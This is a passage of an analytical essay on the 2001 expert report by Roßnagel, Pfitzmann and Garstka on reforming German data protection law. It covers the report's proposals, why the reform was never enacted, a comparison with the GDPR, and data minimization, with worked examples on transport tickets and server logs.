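# The 2001 report by Roßnagel, Pfitzmann and Garstka on modernizing German data protection law

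## Why the report was commissioned and why its reform was never enacted

The Federal Interior Ministry commissioned the expert report *Modernisierung des Datenschutzrechts* ("Modernization of Data Protection Law") as the basis for a complete rewriting of the Federal Data Protection Act. The lawyer Alexander Roßnagel, the computer scientist Andreas Pfitzmann and Berlin's data protection commissioner, Hansjürgen Garstka, wrote it in 2001. They proposed one general statute in place of many special ones, consent as the main ground for processing, data protection built into technology, tools for people to protect their own data, and voluntary audits. The rewriting never reached parliament, and since 2018 a European regulation has governed most of the field.

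### The law before 2001

German data protection has its constitutional basis in the Federal Constitutional Court's judgment of 15 December 1983 in a case about a national census. The court derived a new right to informational self-determination from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free development of the personality. This right lets each person decide, in principle, on the disclosure and use of their own data. The court held that it was incompatible with a society in which citizens can no longer know "who knows what about them, when and on what occasion". The *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung des Innenausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages* (2007), a statement for a parliamentary hearing on data protection reform, still opened with that passage.

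The Bundesdatenschutzgesetz (BDSG), the Federal Data Protection Act, dates from 1977, before the judgment. It applied to federal authorities and private companies, while the states had their own acts for their authorities. Under the BDSG, personal data are information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The controller is the body that decides why and how to process personal data and is legally responsible for that processing. A company that pays a computing firm to run its payroll remains the controller. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2001) sets out the 2001 version of the BDSG clause by clause. Under that version, a controller may process personal data only where a statute permits or orders it or where the person has consented.

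Even then, two further rules limit what a controller may do. Purpose limitation means it may not freely use data for a purpose other than the one it collected them for. Necessity means it may process only the data that purpose requires. A library may ask for a borrower's address to chase overdue books, but it may not ask about the borrower's income, which it does not need. It also may not simply pass the address to a publisher's sales department.

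Directive 95/46/EC added European requirements in 1995. It was meant to create an equal level of data protection across the EU, so that data could move between member states as freely as within one country. Each member state had to implement the directive through its own legislation by 24 October 1998.

### A reform in two stages

Germany missed the deadline for implementing the EU data protection directive. The coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that took office in 1998 inherited a draft amendment. According to Garstka's annual report for 2001, which appears with the state government's comments in the Senat von Berlin's *Stellungnahme des Senats zum Bericht des Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit* (2002), specialists agreed, and the government knew, that the draft neither implemented the directive well nor suited a modern information society. The government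 revised it and sent it to parliament anyway to avoid further delay. It left fundamental reform to a second stage, for which it appointed the three experts.

Germany's federal and state data protection commissioners had not wanted the comprehensive revision of the BDSG, the Federal Data Protection Act, to be postponed. The LfD NRW's *15. Datenschutzbericht 2001* (2001), the annual report of the commissioner for North Rhine-Westphalia, lists a joint resolution of March 1999 under a title that translates as "Modernize data protection law now: do not put off the comprehensive revision of the BDSG".

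The first stage became law on 23 May 2001, two years and seven months late. In the interior committee, the two governing parties had voted for it, the Free Democrats and the socialist PDS had voted against it, and the Christian Democrats had abstained. By then the European Commission had opened infringement proceedings, which the amendment stopped "at the last minute", as the federal data protection commissioner wrote in the *Tätigkeitsbericht 2001 und 2002 des Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz* (2003). The amendment went somewhat beyond the directive, with new provisions on video surveillance, chip cards and data minimization, and the Bundestag paper describes it as the start of a phase of modernization and simplification. But it kept the old structure. Garstka noted that it still treated public and private bodies differently and that several of its definitions did not match the European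 ones.

### The three experts and their diagnosis

Roßnagel held a chair in public law at the University of Kassel. Pfitzmann taught computer science at the Technical University of Dresden and could judge what technology can do, which mattered because the report emphasized technical protection. Garstka had experience of enforcement in both public administration and private companies, which was unusual at the time. *25 Jahre Datenschutz in Berlin*, by the Berliner Beauftragter für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit, recounts that the Berlin office supervised only public administration until 1995, when it took on private companies as well. In many states the interior ministry kept the supervision of private companies for itself.

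In his annual report for 2001, Garstka wrote that German data protection law no longer fitted the way people and organizations processed data, and that it took too little account of the dangers and opportunities of new technology. Those who had to apply the law faced contradictory provisions spread over hundreds of statutes, each covering its own area. Simplifying the law was therefore central to the three experts' thinking.

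The 1983 judgment was partly to blame for the sprawl, as Roßnagel (2011) explained in *Modernes Datenschutzrecht in Europa*, a lecture he gave in Berlin. For data that people are required to hand over, the court had told the legislature to fix the purpose precisely and separately for each area. Legislators therefore wrote data protection clauses into one special statute after another. The court had wanted clear rules that citizens could understand, but there were soon so many that hardly anyone could keep track of them. In 2011 Roßnagel put the number of these statutes at well over 1,000 and said the situation had only got worse since the report.

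In the same lecture he traced the basic concepts to the 1960s and 1970s, when data were processed in computing centres and clerks typed them in from paper forms. The data covered a small part of a person's life, and as long as the controller respected purpose limitation, the person usually knew where the data were. Rules based on a single initial decision about whether a body may process certain data for a certain purpose worked tolerably well then. Once computers around the world were connected, every action online left traces, and nobody could follow where they went or who evaluated them. Roßnagel also counted the European directive of 1995 among the older generation of laws. If that is right, the first stage brought Germany up to a standard that was already out of date.

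### Autumn 2001

The experts finished their report in September 2001 but did not hand it over until 12 November. According to Garstka, the terrorist attacks of 11 September had immediately set off a debate about the role of data protection, and for a while it seemed the wrong time to talk publicly about modernizing it.

Within days of the September 11 attacks, the interior minister, whose ministry had commissioned the report, indicated that data protection needed review and should be loosened wherever it became "protection of terrorists". In *Datenschutz im Internet*, Roßnagel and Pfitzmann called the accusation unjustified because the code of criminal procedure and other statutes, one of them revised only that summer, already allowed extensive surveillance of telecommunications. Garstka similarly argued that nobody had been able to show that data protection law had kept the security agencies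 from foreseeing the attacks.

The ministry meanwhile produced a paper of more than 150 pages proposing new security powers. Garstka wrote that many of the ideas had lain in drawers for years. The ministry's draft bill was dated 12 October. The bill that went to the Bundestag was dated 15 November, three days after the report was handed over, and the Bundestag passed it on 7 December. It allowed the domestic intelligence service to obtain data from banks, airlines, postal companies and telecommunications providers, prepared for the introduction of biometric features in identity papers, and reduced the rights of foreigners. The Federal Justice Ministry had considered long passages unconstitutional.

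Garstka was angry about the counter-terrorism law, but it may have done less damage to data protection than the tone of his report suggests. The Federal Data Protection Commissioner called the final version an acceptable compromise, because for the first time parliament had put a time limit on new security powers and ordered an evaluation of them. A year later Garstka himself reported that his office had seen no serious harm from the law in practice. The law affected the second stage of the reform mainly because the ministry that was supposed to turn the experts' report into a bill spent those months writing the counter-terrorism law instead, under a minister who had just described data protection as part of the problem.

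### Why no bill followed

Peter Schaar, then federal data protection commissioner, wrote in *Ein Datenschutzrecht für das 21. Jahrhundert* (2010) that the attacks had "abruptly ended" the preparations for the second stage. He made the remark in a subordinate clause of a one-page editorial, and the chronology does not support it.

Preparations for the second stage of the data protection reform went on for well over a year. In June 2002, nine months after the attacks, the Berlin Senate, the city-state's government, called this stage urgently necessary. It expected the federal government and the states to examine the experts' proposals and then discuss how many of them could go into a ministry draft. In autumn 2002 the re-elected Social Democrats and Greens promised in their coalition agreement to take the project up again. In May 2003 the Federal Data Protection Commissioner wrote that the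 preparations had moved further ahead and that a working group of commissioners was drafting suggestions on video surveillance for the reform.

Garstka's next annual report, which appears in the Senat von Berlin's *Stellungnahme des Senats zum Bericht des Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit* (2003), describes what had happened in between. Garstka gave the attacks some weight, writing that the project had stalled "certainly also" because the interior ministries were concentrating on terrorism. But he also wrote that it got stuck after the federal government consulted the states, whose replies were mostly critical. Nobody had even condensed the 2001 report into a short paper of key points, the usual first step towards a bill.

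Garstka did not list the states' objections, but Berlin's comments on his report for 2001 give some idea of what they may have been. The experts wanted associations to be able to sue over breaches of data protection law, which the Senat von Berlin thought inadvisable. They also wanted state oversight of the supervisory authorities reconsidered, since the directive required complete independence. Berlin replied that a commissioner who exercises executive power over private companies must remain under the government's legal supervision, because otherwise parliament could hold nobody responsible. Berlin raised these objections even though it supported the reform in general. The experts also wanted one authority for the public and the private sector, which would have taken a task away from every interior ministry that supervised companies itself. If those ministries answered the survey, as seems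 likely, their criticism is not surprising.

Roßnagel offered a different, more general explanation in the 2011 lecture. He cited a rule, which he attributed to the constitutional lawyer Ernst Forsthoff, that the more general an interest is, the harder it is to organize and push through. Everyone has a diffuse interest in informational self-determination, while the companies that would lose from a stricter law know exactly what they would lose and have lobbyists. In Roßnagel's view, the general interest had barely withstood such lobbying over a set of limited amendments in 2009, and he concluded from this that a full reform had little hope.

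This is plausible as a forecast but weak as an account of 2001 to 2003, because the resistance that Garstka recorded came from state governments. The closest supporting evidence is a federal freedom of information act that was almost ready for adoption in the same legislative period. The government stopped it at the last moment, mainly because of criticism from business, according to Garstka's annual report for 2002. Organized business could therefore stop a bill in those years, but the data protection reform never reached that stage.

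Roßnagel's other explanation, which fits the record better, is that a reform "in one piece" demanded too much of German politics, partly because the pressure to modernize varies so much between areas of life and people disagree about how much to legislate for future developments. The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection (Bundesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz) had noted the same difficulty in 2003. The commissioner liked the proposals but pointed out that they set a basic direction and were not yet drafted rules, and that legislators would have to fit them into Germany's already very detailed body of law. Enacting the report required first going through hundreds of statutes, most of them the responsibility of another ministry or a state.

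The second stage also had no deadline, which seems important. Even the threat of proceedings before the European Court had barely been enough to make Germany pass a modest amendment, years late and based on a draft that its own sponsors thought poor. There was no comparable pressure to pass the full reform. The attacks diverted the ministry's attention from it in the last year before an election, the survey then provided reasons to wait, and supporters in the Bundestag had no text to put to a vote. On this reading, 11 September explains why the reform stalled at the outset, but not why the coalition failed to keep the promise it made in autumn 2002, or why there was still no bill when the interior committee held its hearing on 5 March 2007. The *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung des Innenausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages* for that day asks again whether the existing concepts are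 fit for the future, now with radio tags, internet telephony and Web 2.0 as the examples.

### Repairs, key points and the GDPR

A series of data scandals and several fundamental court rulings finally led the Bundestag to pass two amendments to the BDSG in 2009. They covered credit scoring, credit agencies and the trade in addresses for advertising, required companies to disclose data breaches, and strengthened the supervisory authorities. A separate bill on data protection audits failed the same year. Schaar welcomed parts of the package but called the whole essentially repair work. Roßnagel was harsher. He counted 1,429 words in the eleven subsections of section 28, the basic provision for private companies. He argued that each new reaction to a scandal added further exceptions, and exceptions to exceptions, to a structure that nobody revised, which made a law meant to give citizens rights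 harder for them to read.

The commissioners then tried to restart the larger debate themselves. At their meeting in Stuttgart on 18 March 2010 they adopted a paper of key points, which the Konferenz der Datenschutzbeauftragten des Bundes und der Länder published as *Ein modernes Datenschutzrecht für das 21. Jahrhundert* (2010). Much of it resembled the 2001 report. The commissioners argued that the law's core concepts came from the age of the mainframe and that many special rules had made it unintelligible. The BDSG gave way to any other federal provision on personal data, and they wanted the general act to apply unless a special statute departed from it expressly and unambiguously. They also asked for the same rules for public and private bodies as far as possible, for data protection in the design of products, and for penalties where controllers ignored the basic principles. Their additions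 included a general ban on building personal profiles.

Nine years after the experts' report, the commissioners were asking for much the same thing, again in the form of principles. They wrote in their foreword that the paper deliberately contained only key points. In 2011, Roßnagel therefore suggested developing their sketch into a model statute, which parliament could enact piece by piece without losing sight of the whole. He also worried that the European Commission, which was revising the directive, would insist on full harmonization and allow no national departures. Germany might then be unable to modernize anything important until the next European overhaul, perhaps twenty years later.

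On 27 April 2016 the EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) rather than a stricter directive. The GDPR replaced the 1995 directive and, as a regulation, needed no national statute to take effect. From 25 May 2018 it applied directly in every member state. The next comprehensive German bill, the Bundesministerium des Innern's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung des Datenschutzrechts an die Verordnung (EU) 2016/679* (2016), therefore aimed only to adapt German data protection law to the regulation, as its title shows.

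The Bundestag did keep some room to legislate. In his lecture slides *Schritte zur Modernisierung*, Roßnagel (2017) pointed out that the GDPR takes precedence over national law, but that national legislators may make its provisions more specific, complete them, and use some 70 opening clauses, which expressly permit national rules. This no longer leaves room for a general statute of the kind he, Pfitzmann and Garstka had designed, although it might for individual proposals.

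## A single general statute resting on consent

In 2001 hundreds of special statutes took precedence over Germany's general data protection act, and the three experts wanted to reverse that order. Garstka summarized their proposals in his annual report for 2001, which the Senat von Berlin published with its own comments. Roßnagel and Pfitzmann explained part of the reasoning in their 2002 article on internet data protection.

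### One act for most processing

The general statute would contain the rules on when and how anyone may process personal data. It would also cover the design of technology, data security, internal organization, supervision and self-regulation. A special statute could depart from it only where a field had unusual tasks or particularly sensitive data. Garstka gave security as an example of such a field.

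The experts wanted precise rules with as few open balancing clauses as possible. Such a clause permits processing when the controller's interest outweighs that of the person concerned, but leaves open how to compare the two. Section 28 of the BDSG contained one for private companies. The company weighs its own interest against the person's, and the person may never hear about it.

A general act is hard to write without vague clauses, because the same sentence has to fit both a telephone company and a landlord. The experts tried to avoid such clauses by leaving many decisions to the people concerned, through consent, and much of the detail to industry, through self-regulation. Much of the structure therefore depends on consent, and if consent proves weak, the legislature has to go back to vague clauses or to special statutes.

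Telecommunications and internet services had their own data protection rules, which the experts wanted to move into the general act. Garstka wrote that the high level of protection in these two fields had to set the standard for the whole act. Roßnagel recalled in his 2011 lecture that the internet statutes of the 1990s had tightened the rules on transparency, purpose limitation and necessity. The merger would thus have raised the requirements for companies that did little or no business online.

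### The grounds for processing

Garstka wrote that the existing ban on processing without consent or a statutory basis contradicted the nature of an information society. The experts instead proposed a general permission to process data if the controller observed the statute's principles and the processing would obviously not adversely affect the person. A sports club that keeps its members' telephone numbers to tell them about cancelled matches would probably have qualified.

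In 1983 the Federal Constitutional Court held that automated processing means no piece of data is trivial any longer, because its significance depends on what it is combined with. This is a serious difficulty for a permission based on harmlessness. The experts could answer that the permission depended on the effect of the processing as a whole, and that purpose limitation would stop the club from matching its list with other data. But the club would still decide for itself whether harm was obviously absent, so the permission would still contain a small balancing clause. Because the absence of harm must be obvious, doubtful cases would at least fall outside the permission.

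For other processing, the main legal ground was to be opt-in consent, which means the controller may start only after the person agrees. Under an opt-out rule, the controller may start at once and has to stop only if the person objects. Roßnagel and Pfitzmann wanted opt-in to replace most, but not all, of the statutory permissions for compulsory processing. A tax office, for example, could hardly work on consent.

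A contract or an application to a public authority could take the place of consent. Someone who orders a book expects the seller to use their address for delivery, so a separate consent form would be unnecessary. The order would not entitle the seller to pass the address on, because the data would be subject to strict purpose limitation, which Garstka described as the mirror image of consent. System data protection was meant to support this limit technically, through products that can carry out only the processing the purpose allows.

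Garstka thought consent was at risk of not being voluntary whenever a person depends on the controller, as he thought employees always do. The same worry applies to some of the substitutes for consent. A person who applies for unemployment benefit has no other office to go to, so the application shows little about what they would freely agree to. Their main protection is the necessity rule.

### Processing without targeted personal reference

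The experts also distinguished two kinds of processing by purpose. Processing has a targeted personal reference if the controller wants to use the data in connection with a person, as with personnel files, contract data and customer records. Processing has no targeted personal reference if it involves personal data only because a technical service or communication between machines requires them. The experts proposed lower requirements for this second kind if the controller kept the data to the necessary minimum, used them only for the technical purpose and deleted them immediately afterwards.

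A server that forwards an email, for example, reads the addresses of the sender and the recipient and the network address of the machine that delivered the message. These can all be personal data, but the operator has no interest in the people they relate to. The server meets all the conditions if it reads only the data it needs, uses them only for forwarding and deletes them once the next server has accepted the message. The rule is especially useful for the recipient's data, because the recipient may have no contract with the operator, and the operator cannot ask the recipient for consent before delivering the message.

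Garstka's summary does not say which requirements would have been lower. Roßnagel gave a fuller version in 2011. He suggested that controllers should not have to inform people beforehand, and that people who asked for access should receive a description of how the system works instead of their individual data. In return, he wanted protection against misuse of the data for other purposes and a ban on exploiting the data.

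Now suppose the operator keeps the server's logs to find out which users write to car dealers, and sells advertising on that basis. The machine and the data are the same as before, but the lighter rules no longer apply because the operator now wants to know something about the users. The general permission does not apply either, because the processing is not obviously harmless. Roßnagel and Pfitzmann described companies that had compiled millions of profiles from the internet, each with hundreds of characteristics, and sold them to anyone who paid. Businesses used such profiles to decide on services, conditions and prices. The email contract cannot replace consent, since delivering messages does not require advertising. The operator would have to ask its users for consent, and would probably have to remove everyone else's addresses from the logs.

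A harder case is an operator that keeps logs for a week to trace faults and attacks. Its purpose is still technical, but it doesn't delete the data immediately, so it would no longer qualify for the lighter rules unless tracing faults counts as part of the service. That may be too strict for anyone who has to run a server, but there is a good reason to require immediate deletion. An inspector can check whether logs exist but not what the operator intends to do with them, so without this duty the inspector would have to rely on the operator's own account of its purpose.

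### The argument for consent

Roßnagel and Pfitzmann gave their case for consent in a few sentences. Written out in full, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The right to informational self-determination leaves decisions about personal data, in principle, to the person concerned.
2. A statute that permits processing regardless of the person's wishes takes this decision away from them, and the legislature has to settle each kind of conflict itself.
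3. People and controllers can resolve many of these conflicts on their own, as the parties to a contract do.
4. The law can ensure that people consent voluntarily even when the controller is much more powerful.
5. Consent should therefore be the main ground for processing, with opt-in in place of most statutory permissions.

The constitutional premise is the least controversial, although the right has limits and some processing must remain compulsory. The claim about the legislature's workload also fits the history of the special statutes. Most of the disagreement is about whether people can settle these conflicts themselves and whether the law can make their consent voluntary.

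Roßnagel and Pfitzmann wrote that there is usually a considerable imbalance of power between the parties, and concluded that the law must ensure that consent is voluntary. In the same article, they listed the people who need protection: employees, insurance customers, bank customers whose data go to the credit agency Schufa, and citizens who face credit agencies and address traders. But few of these people are in a good position to refuse consent. An employee may fear for their job, and a borrower who refuses a credit check may get no loan. An address trader often has no contact with the people on its lists.

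The law can forbid a company to demand consent for data that its service does not need. A customer of an online shop can then buy a book and refuse the advertising. The ban does less for a job applicant who agrees to everything to seem cooperative. To protect such applicants, the legislature has to decide what an employer may ask, which means writing the kind of special rule that consent was supposed to make unnecessary. The experts did allow for special rules, but relying on consent seems to eliminate fewer of them than their argument implies.

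Roßnagel raised a different problem in 2011. He thought that people could still escape the risks of the internet by staying offline, but not those of computing built into cars, buildings and everyday objects. Informing people each time such devices collected data would mean interrupting them thousands of times a day, which nobody would accept. Devices that learn from their users' behaviour also build profiles for purposes that nobody fixed beforehand. Someone who uses a device to extend their memory wants it to store everything, because they cannot know what they will later want to remember. In such cases even a willing and attentive person does not know what they are consenting to. Roßnagel regarded this as a flaw in the concepts of data protection law that better enforcement would not fix.

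Roßnagel suggested treating the voluntary use of a supportive device as an opt-in, provided that users can choose and configure its data protection functions. Software could also give or refuse consent on their behalf. This seems reasonable for someone who buys a fitness watch, but it does not cover a visitor whose voice is recorded by a device in someone else's home. Roßnagel also held that people cannot avoid this kind of computing, so it is unclear how voluntary their use of it can be. He wanted to supplement the rules on whether processing may begin with rules on design and on each later step. That gives consent a smaller role than the 2002 article did, and the change seems right because consent works best when people face few decisions and can refuse without serious consequences.

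### Self-regulation, supervision and lawsuits

Industries or single companies were to fill in the details of the general act with binding rules, which they could write faster than parliament could pass a statute. Garstka added that these rules must not simply serve the interests of one trade association, and that recognized data protection and consumer associations would have to take part. Roßnagel and Pfitzmann wanted the law to set the goals and provide for substitute measures if self-regulation failed. Such measures matter because an industry that is satisfied with the existing situation has little reason to finish its rules.

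Garstka wanted a single supervisory authority for the public and private sectors. He also wanted the authorities to be able to order a private company to block, delete or destroy data it had processed unlawfully. The 2001 amendment had let them inspect companies on their own initiative and impose fines, but he still found their powers too weak.

The dispute over the data protection authorities' independence was about the meaning of "with complete independence" in the 1995 directive. The Senat von Berlin read the phrase as independence from the bodies that the authorities inspect. It wanted to keep its legal supervision of the commissioner to preserve accountability to parliament. A subcommittee of Berlin's parliament had heard Garstka's request to abolish that supervision in July 2001 and had not taken it up, for the same reasons. Garstka pointed to early signs from Brussels that the German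 arrangements were incompatible with the directive.

The European Commission opened proceedings in July 2005 and sued Germany in November 2007. The federal government defended the states with much the same arguments as Berlin had used. The European Court of Justice ruled against Germany in *Commission v Germany* (2010). It took "complete" independence to exclude any outside influence, including that of the state. The court accepted that the governments only wanted to ensure that the authorities obeyed the law. But a state government may have contracts with the company under inspection, want access to its data for tax or police purposes, or wish to protect an important local employer. The court held that the mere risk of political influence was enough to compromise independence, because an authority may adjust its decisions in advance to what its overseers are likely to accept.

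The court answered the objection about democracy by saying that parliament or the government may appoint the head of an authority, and that parliament may define its powers and require reports. The authority also remains subject to the courts. This meets most of the German government's concern, because parliament keeps other means of control even though it loses a minister whom it can blame for a single decision. The ruling covered state scrutiny "whatever form it takes", so the German government could not defend its scrutiny by arguing that it checked only legality. The ruling did not require a single authority for both sectors. More than a year later, the European Commission was still pressing Germany to comply, as the blogger Dissent (2011) noted in *European Commission requests Germany to ensure independence of data supervisory authority*.

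Garstka thought it desirable to let competitors sue as well as associations. The Senat von Berlin objected to lawsuits by associations without giving a reason, but the case for them is fairly strong in a system based on consent. If a company uses an unfair consent form for a million customers, each customer loses too little to go to court, but an association could challenge the form once for all of them. Competitors also have a motive to sue, because they may lose business to a company that saves money by ignoring the law. The risk is that companies will sue rivals over harmless formal mistakes. Roßnagel still supported both kinds of lawsuit in 2011, arguing that protection must not depend on individuals enforcing their own rights.

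### Comparison with the GDPR

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) took up some of these ideas and left out others.

| Proposal of 2001 | Position under the GDPR | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One general act with few special rules | One regulation, with many opening clauses for national law | Changed |
| General permission for obviously harmless processing | Article 6 always requires one of six grounds | Absent |
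| Consent as the main ground | Article 6 lists consent beside five other grounds, without ranking them | Changed |
| Safeguards for voluntary consent | Article 7 sets conditions for consent | Adopted |
| Lighter rules for processing without targeted personal reference | No such category | Absent |
| Self-regulation within a legal framework | Article 40 provides for codes of conduct | Changed |
| Independent supervision | Article 52 requires complete independence | Adopted |
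| One authority for both sectors | Member states may have one or several authorities | Left to national law |
| Lawsuits by associations | Article 80 allows them with a mandate; without one, national law decides | Changed |
| Lawsuits by competitors | Article 80 does not mention them | Absent |

The GDPR departs furthest from the report in Article 6. Besides consent, its grounds for processing are a contract, a legal obligation, a person's vital interests, a public task and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party. The last ground applies unless the interests of the person concerned outweigh those legitimate interests, and public authorities cannot use it for their official tasks. It is the kind of open balancing clause that the experts wanted to avoid. A mail-order company, for example, may be able to rely on it to send catalogues to its customers unless they object, which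 comes close to an opt-out rule.

When a controller does rely on consent, Article 7 requires it to be able to prove the consent and to make it as easy to withdraw as to give. Anyone judging whether consent was voluntary must pay particular attention to whether a company made a contract conditional on consent to processing that the contract does not need. This is close to what the experts wanted for unequal relationships, but it helps only people whose consent the controller needs.

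Associations that represent controllers or the firms that process data for them draft the codes of conduct under Article 40 of the GDPR, and a supervisory authority has to approve them. Consumer associations have no guaranteed part in the drafting. The EU kept the rules for electronic communications separate, leaving them to another regulation that was still being planned when Roßnagel (2018) assessed the GDPR in *Datenschutz-Grundverordnung*. He found that the GDPR brought neither uniform data protection law in Europe nor rules adequate to modern challenges, but that it might improve enforcement. Roßnagel and Geminn (2019), in *Evaluation der Datenschutz-Grundverordnung aus Verbrauchersicht*, counted the right to complain and the penalties for violations among the GDPR's improvements for consumers.

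## Data minimization and privacy by design

Consent and the other legal grounds determine whether a controller may process personal data. Roßnagel, Pfitzmann and Garstka also wanted systems to produce less of this data in the first place. German law calls this *Datenvermeidung und Datensparsamkeit* (data avoidance and data economy), and in English it is usually called data minimization.

### Necessity and minimization

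The necessity rule concerns which data a given system needs for a given purpose, whereas data minimization concerns whether another system could serve the same purpose with less personal data or none.

Minimization often relies on anonymity or pseudonymity. Data are anonymous if connecting them with a person is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Data are pseudonymous if a label, such as a customer number, replaces the name. Anyone with the list that matches labels to names can still identify the person. The BDSG amendment, as the Bundestag printed it in April 2001, defines pseudonymization by its aim of making identification impossible or considerably harder.

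Electronic tickets, a current issue at the time, show the difference between the two rules. The LfD NRW gave the "intelligent transport ticket" its own section in the 2001 report. Suppose a transport company charges by distance and time of day, and a commuter makes 40 trips in a month. Each trip produces three items of data: the entry stop, the exit stop and the time.

| Ticket | What the company stores about the commuter | Items after 40 trips |
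|---|---|---|
| Named account with a monthly bill | Name, address, bank account, card number, all trips | 4 + 120 = 124 |
| Card under a pseudonym | Card number, all trips | 1 + 120 = 121 |
| Anonymous prepaid card | Nothing that connects a trip with a person or with another trip | 0 |

The necessity rule would probably allow all 124 items for the named account, because the company needs them to send an itemized bill and collect payment. It would only stop the company from asking for more, such as a date of birth. Under minimization, the company would also have to justify having a monthly bill at all.

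The pseudonymous card leaves out only three items of data, but they include the name. Omitting the name protects the commuter less than it seems to, because someone who boards at one stop every weekday morning and returns from another every evening reveals roughly where they live and work, and a colleague might recognize them. If the commuter tops up the card from a bank account, the company may also recover the name.

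The prepaid card holds the balance and, during a trip, the entry stop. The exit gate deducts the fare without storing the card's serial number. The company can still count passengers at each stop, which is enough to plan its timetable, but it cannot block a lost card or refund the balance. If the gates do store the serial number, the card is pseudonymous rather than anonymous.

In January 2025, the European Court of Justice decided a case in which the French association Mousse had objected to a railway booking site that made customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". The court held that the railway company did not need this information to perform the contract, since it could address customers neutrally. By considering an alternative, the court brought necessity a little closer to minimization, but the alternative concerned only the form of greeting and left the named ticket unchanged.

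The necessity rule has little force when the purpose of data processing is open. Pohle argued in *Kausalitäten, Korrelationen und Datenschutzrecht* (2014) that methods based on correlation do not fit the rule's assumptions. An analyst who does not know beforehand which data will matter can call almost any item necessary. Pohle therefore wanted to strengthen data minimization as a substitute for a necessity rule that had become "toothless" in this field. Roßnagel reached a similar view in his 2011 lecture. For systems that adapt to individual users, he wanted the law to require anonymous and pseudonymous use more strongly, and to turn necessity into a rule about when to delete data.

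This seems right for a supermarket that wants to know which products people buy together, because it can find out from receipts without names. The principle is less helpful if the supermarket wants to predict what a particular customer will buy. That purpose requires a link to the customer, and the legislature has to decide whether to allow it at all.

### What the law already contained

Data minimization became part of German law in May 2001, while the experts were still working on their report. Section 3a of the BDSG required controllers to design and choose their systems with the aim of using no personal data or as little as possible. In particular, they had to anonymize or pseudonymize data where this was possible and the effort was proportionate to the protection it gave.

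Garstka wrote in his annual report, published by the Senat von Berlin, that the legislature had taken this principle from the law on online and media services. Roßnagel also credited the internet statutes of the 1990s with introducing it. One of these, the *Gesetz über den Datenschutz bei Telediensten*, the act on data protection in online services, dates from 22 July 1997. The principle was also under discussion for the general data protection act before the coalition of 1998 took office. A bill from the 1994–1998 parliament, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes (BDSG)*, listed necessity and data avoidance as separate principles.

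Section 3a sets an aim for the design of systems and makes the use of pseudonyms depend on the effort involved. This wording is softer than Garstka's description of the section, which included a duty to offer anonymous or pseudonymous procedures. The interior committee still warned in its paper that the section might require federal authorities and businesses to spend more on communications technology, though it could not estimate how much.

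Roßnagel, Pfitzmann and Garstka built on this clause in their report. They wanted systems to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use from the start. Where that was impossible, controllers should remove or replace names as early as they could. They also proposed rules to prevent accidental identification and to limit the damage if it happened anyway. Finally, they wanted to extend the requirements beyond controllers to the products controllers buy.

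### System data protection

System data protection means designing a system so that it can process data only in lawful ways. Data minimization is one way to achieve this, and restricting access is another. A hospital may need a patient's full record, for example, but its software can open that record only for the staff treating the patient. The hospital holds the same amount of data, but fewer people can misuse it. English-speaking specialists now call the general approach of system data protection "privacy by design", a name that became common only after the report.

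Roßnagel, Pfitzmann and Garstka argued for data minimization mainly because people lose control of their data online and cannot enforce deletion. Real self-determination therefore requires a choice about whether the data are created at all. This is a strong argument for minimization but a much weaker one for access controls, because they protect data that already exist.

Roßnagel and Pfitzmann also argued that protective technology works worldwide, while German law stops at the border. An encryption program that a user installs at home does work the same wherever the message goes, but system data protection on a foreign company's servers exists only if the company decides to build it. They expected technology companies to find answers to technical threats much faster than legislators do. But companies also learn quickly how to collect data, as the trade in online profiles shows, so how fast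 they learn matters less than how they make money.

In 2011 Roßnagel went further and argued that the law need not forbid what technology prevents. People can break a rule of conduct but not a technical limit, he said, so protective technology can make inspections and penalties unnecessary. The 2002 article was more cautious and called for legal rules to supplement the technology.

Whoever controls the technology can remove its limits. If the transport company's software has no function for searching trips by card number, a clerk cannot get around that, but the company can order an update. The federal data protection commissioner described the general problem in the activity report that the Bundestag printed in 2003. New systems could locate mobile phones, and the planned motorway toll for trucks would record drivers' routes. The commissioner had no objection in principle to individual uses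 with a legal basis, such as finding people in danger. But together these systems created a surveillance structure that could later serve quite different purposes, including locating people without their consent.

Linking data can have the same effect even if nobody changes the ticket system. An employer that obtained the pseudonymous trips could compare the arrival times with its own door records and soon know which card belongs to which employee, although neither set of data identifies the commuter's trips on its own.

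The anonymous prepaid card offers better protection. If the company reprograms its gates to record card numbers, it can track future trips, but it cannot reconstruct past ones from data it never stored. Roßnagel's argument is therefore convincing for data that do not exist, as long as the system stays the same. In all other cases, the law still has to forbid people from changing the system for another purpose or reidentifying the data. Roßnagel accepted much of this, and in the same lecture he called for precautionary rules on sensor data and pseudonymous preferences that someone might later connect with a person.

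Inspections also remain necessary, because a passenger cannot see what a gate stores. *Datenschutz und Technik III* (2025), a set of lecture slides from ULD, the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein, links trustworthiness to visible measures that others can verify.

### Makers and public buyers

Garstka wrote that the legislature should require and promote the development of protective technology. The experts proposed requirements for products, certificates for products that meet a good standard, and a duty for public bodies to prefer protective technology. Roßnagel and Pfitzmann wanted this preference to apply to certified products in public procurement.

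Makers are included because buyers often cannot change a product's design themselves. If a dentist's patient software cannot delete old records, the dentist breaks the law by using a product that the maker may legally sell. Roßnagel wrote in 2011 that controllers are subject to the design decisions of others. He said makers should have to check whether their products comply with data protection law, document these checks for certain systems, warn buyers of remaining risks and deliver products with protective default settings. Garstka's summary mentions product requirements only in general terms, so it is unclear how much of this list goes back to 2001.

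Public procurement would have encouraged makers to build in data protection without directly requiring it. When thousands of authorities prefer software that can delete records, makers have a reason to add the function, and private buyers benefit too. The public sector was to become a pioneer in this way. But other considerations can outweigh a preference. An authority with a tight budget may decide that a cheaper program is good enough. The preference also has no effect if no protective product is on the market.

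### The rules in the GDPR

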